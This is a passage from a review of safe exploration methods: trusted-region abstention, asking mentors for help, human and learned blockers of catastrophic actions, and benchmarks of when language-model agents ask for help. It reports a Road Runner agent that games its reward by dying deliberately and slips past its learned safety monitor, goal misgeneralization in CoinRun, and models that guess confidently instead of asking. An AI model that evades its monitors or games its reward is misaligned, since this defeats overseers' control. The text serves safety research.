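An average can be infinite even though every distance is finite. For example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the sum grows without limit. The proof also works for an algorithm that commits with a fixed probability, as ε-greedy would, or that first abstains for a fixed number of rounds.

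No real loss is infinite, and capping the distances can make the expected loss look modest. If the distances in the example are capped at about a million and L = 1, the first trial loses only 20 on average, but about one run in 500,000 loses a million. A designer who tests the system a few thousand times will probably never see such a loss.

The other result concerns the limits of caution. Suppose every context in a run of T rounds is at distance T. Committing may earn 1 everywhere, or it may earn 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT at that distance. The system can't tell which is true without committing. If the two possibilities are equally likely, its options are:

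- Never commit. The system misses T units of reward if committing was good, so its expected regret is T/2.
- Commit at some point. The system loses LT − 1 at once if committing was bad, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.

Both grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T). With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the two figures are 500 and 499.5.

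In the proof, the contexts move further away as the run gets longer, so a single mistake always loses about as much reward as the whole run could gain. If the contexts stayed at a distance of 10 with L = 1, a trial would lose at most 9, and a long run would make it worthwhile. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an agent can recover the loss from any error in their model if the run is long enough, which isn't true of a trap it can never leave.

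### Exploring inside a trusted region

When contexts come from a fixed distribution, some caution is enough. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, and divide it into small bins.
2. If the context is outside the region, abstain.
3. If it is inside, take the average reward from past commitments in that bin and add one margin for noise and another for variation within the bin. If the total is negative, abstain.
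4. Otherwise commit and update the average.

If the average in a bin is −2 and the margins are 1.5 and 0.1, even the most favorable estimate is −0.4, so the system never commits in that bin again.

The algorithm thus combines a list of known-safe contexts with UCB's optimism inside the trusted region, but commitments in that region can still lose a lot. With T = 500,000, its radius is about 13, so a single commitment could lose about 13L. The radius doesn't depend on L, so if L were 1,000, the algorithm could lose about 13,000 in one round. A designer who knows L and the largest tolerable loss could divide that loss by L to get a safer radius.

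The expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^{2})\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr(\|x\|\ge\ln T),$$

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers the reward that the system misses by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, but with many features the first is almost linear. Leaving out the logarithms, halving the average regret per round takes 8 times as many rounds with one feature, about 4,000 times as many with ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many with 100.

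Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 rounds. They drew the contexts from either a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, or a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common. The reward for committing was either always 1 or 1 − |x|, which falls as the context x moves away from zero. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard UCB algorithm did well in three, but did terribly with Cauchy contexts and the 1 − |x| reward. Caution was necessary only in that case, but a designer may not know in advance which case applies.

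Caution also had a lasting drawback. With the Cauchy distribution, about 5% of contexts are outside the trusted region, and a run 500,000 times as long would only halve that share. The simulations satisfied the algorithm's assumptions, including a known L. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with any other risk-sensitive method because they couldn't find one that fitted their model.

Abstaining makes sense only if doing nothing is harmless. A document recommender can show nothing, as Bouneffouf's workshop version did when no past context was similar enough. But a car in fast traffic has to act, and a doctor who withholds treatment may let the patient die. In those cases the reward for abstaining isn't 0, and the system needs to fall back on a trusted baseline or ask a person for help.

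### Asking a mentor

A system that abstains may also keep abstaining where its policy would have worked. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current context. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. Even with a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of surviving 5,000 rounds is below 1%.

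Regret is now the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

To avoid asking every time, the agent has to reuse old advice. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in context x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. The key assumption is local generalization:

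$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

It means that advice for one context is nearly as safe in a similar one. If L = 0.1 and the two contexts are 0.05 apart, reusing the advice adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

Without this assumption, even a very simple mentor can be impossible to follow. Suppose contexts are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 30,000 intervals. The mentor takes the same action in all but one, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has a 97% chance of never asking about the special interval, although it will encounter that interval about 33 times. The usual action is fatal there, and searching for the interval by trying the special action is almost certainly fatal too. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent whose questions become rare is nearly certain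 to cause a catastrophe.

Local generalization isn't enough either. Suppose the right action varies unpredictably from one interval to the next. With L = 1, a wrong action now adds an average risk of only about 1 in 120,000, but the agent has to guess in almost every round. After a million rounds and about 480,000 wrong guesses, its chance of survival is about 2%, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

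The mentor's policy therefore also has to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues express this with the VC and Littlestone dimensions, two standard measures of how complicated a family's patterns can be. Under these assumptions, their algorithm does the following:

1. Ask the mentor at random from time to time, and give more weight to policies that match the answers.
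2. In other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and see what action it proposes.
3. If the mentor has recommended that action in a nearby context, take it. Otherwise ask.

Learning from the answers keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. With n features, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The table evaluates these rates for a million rounds, with constants of 1 and no logarithms.

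| Features (n) | Share of rounds with a question | Risk added to the mentor's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are rough worst-case upper limits, so an actual agent might do much better. Still, the theorem's guarantee is weak with ten or more features.

The agent also learns to be only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost perfectly safe, it may be better not to build it.

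### Keeping up with the mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to MDPs where some mistakes are permanent, nobody resets the agent, and the agent must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe.

A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Without help, an agent can only guess, but it can find out by asking the mentor once. Regret here is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's total reward. If rewards are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell has a regret of about T over T steps.

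The proof has three steps:

1. An algorithm that learns to predict the mentor from constant feedback can also learn from answers to randomly timed questions.
2. Adding the distance check turns it into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

The last step is surprising because an agent could stay safe by doing nothing. It works because the guarantee in step 2 holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so "catastrophe" can mean any departure from the mentor's path into worse states. If the total added risk is at most δ, the agent loses at most about δT in reward over T rounds. With δ = 0.001 and T = 10,000, the loss is at most about 10 units.

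Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is again barely slower than T when n is large. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first sublinear guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states. They also write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because of the computation it needs and partly because the agent learns only from its questions. They expect that giving the agent existing data at the start could improve the bounds considerably.

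The agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly. In the paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable measure has to treat them as quite different. Bouneffouf's similarity test has the same problem, and the high error rates of detectors for unfamiliar images suggest that it is far from solved.

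*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when an agent overlooks the relevant difference from training. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game where agents often learn a goal that matches the real one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unexpected place couldn't make the situation look unfamiliar.

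### A human who blocks catastrophic actions

An agent that can't recognize danger won't know when to ask for help, so an older approach puts a person in charge of intervening. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent play Atari games, slowed down so the human could keep up. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and the Blocker took over from the human for the rest of training.

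| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking didn't seem to slow learning. In Pong, the same Blocker worked for several other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

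Penalties without blocking were less effective, because the agents mostly learned to avoid catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve. The probability that a trained agent would choose a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay on even after the agent has mastered the game.

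Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of the first level and score more points there than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not stop this because the position looked unlike its training examples.

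Spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels reduced deaths by a factor of 20, but the remaining rate still amounts to about 100 deaths per million frames. A learned gate is more likely to fail here than in ε-greedy, because an agent that is rewarded for a catastrophe will keep repeating any catastrophic action the gate fails to block, while ε-greedy's random draws don't favor those actions.

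The human worked for about four hours per game. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time with a simple formula:

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where t is the time the human needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the human had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, the researchers estimate at least a year.

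The safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to train a Blocker to recognize danger. The experiments also included only catastrophes that the human could prevent at the last moment, unlike a car crash that can be avoided only by braking earlier.

An agent can save human time by calling for help itself. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognize and avoid irreversible states, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. Their method needed fewer interventions than existing methods. Asking afterwards is fine when someone can pick up an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but it's too late after a crash.

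### Knowing when to ask

More capable agents don't necessarily ask for help at the right time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 programming and database tasks in which people had removed or obscured essential information. Each task had three to five such gaps, which the agent could fill by asking a simulated human. The table shows the share of tasks that each of four leading models from early 2026 solved within three attempts.

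| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The scoring is strict, so an agent that fills four of five gaps still fails. But the models also missed many gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the gaps, and only 54% of its questions were relevant. No model asked about more than half of the gaps in the programming tasks. The GPT models tended to guess confidently instead of asking.

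Asking good questions seems to depend on training as much as ability. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about more of the missing information, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain where it hadn't trained. However, the benchmark measures whether agents notice missing information, and an agent that does this well could still fail to notice danger.

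An agent may need to do some exploration to ask good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had tools for inspecting the database, but only 11% when the researchers removed them. A gate in a critical context might therefore block actions that change something but still let the agent inspect its environment.

Whether an agent should ask for help depends on the helper's ability as well as its own. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that estimates how well it would do alone and whether a human's help is likely to improve the result, since operators differ in expertise. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for a harder case, where the agent has to decide when to hand over control to an expert it never worked with in training.

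Even an excellent helper may be too busy to answer every question. If 20 agents each ask in 10% of rounds, they produce two questions per round on average, which is too many for a person who can answer only one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, and in each period it can search for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 30%, but after three failures the next one succeeds with probability 8%.

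Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can't decide whether to ask for help based on its own uncertainty alone. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer next also depends on the other agents' questions. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced the average cost by 18% to 31% compared with common rules for when to ask.

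The model assigns a fixed penalty to each period a question goes unanswered. This assumption suits a purchasing agent, which can leave an order unsent until the manager replies. If the manager is available in one period out of ten, the average wait is about ten periods, and the only harm is delay. A drone that is unsure where to land can also wait, but only until its battery runs low. A surgical robot that meets unexpected bleeding needs an answer within seconds, so the surgeon has to be in the room already.
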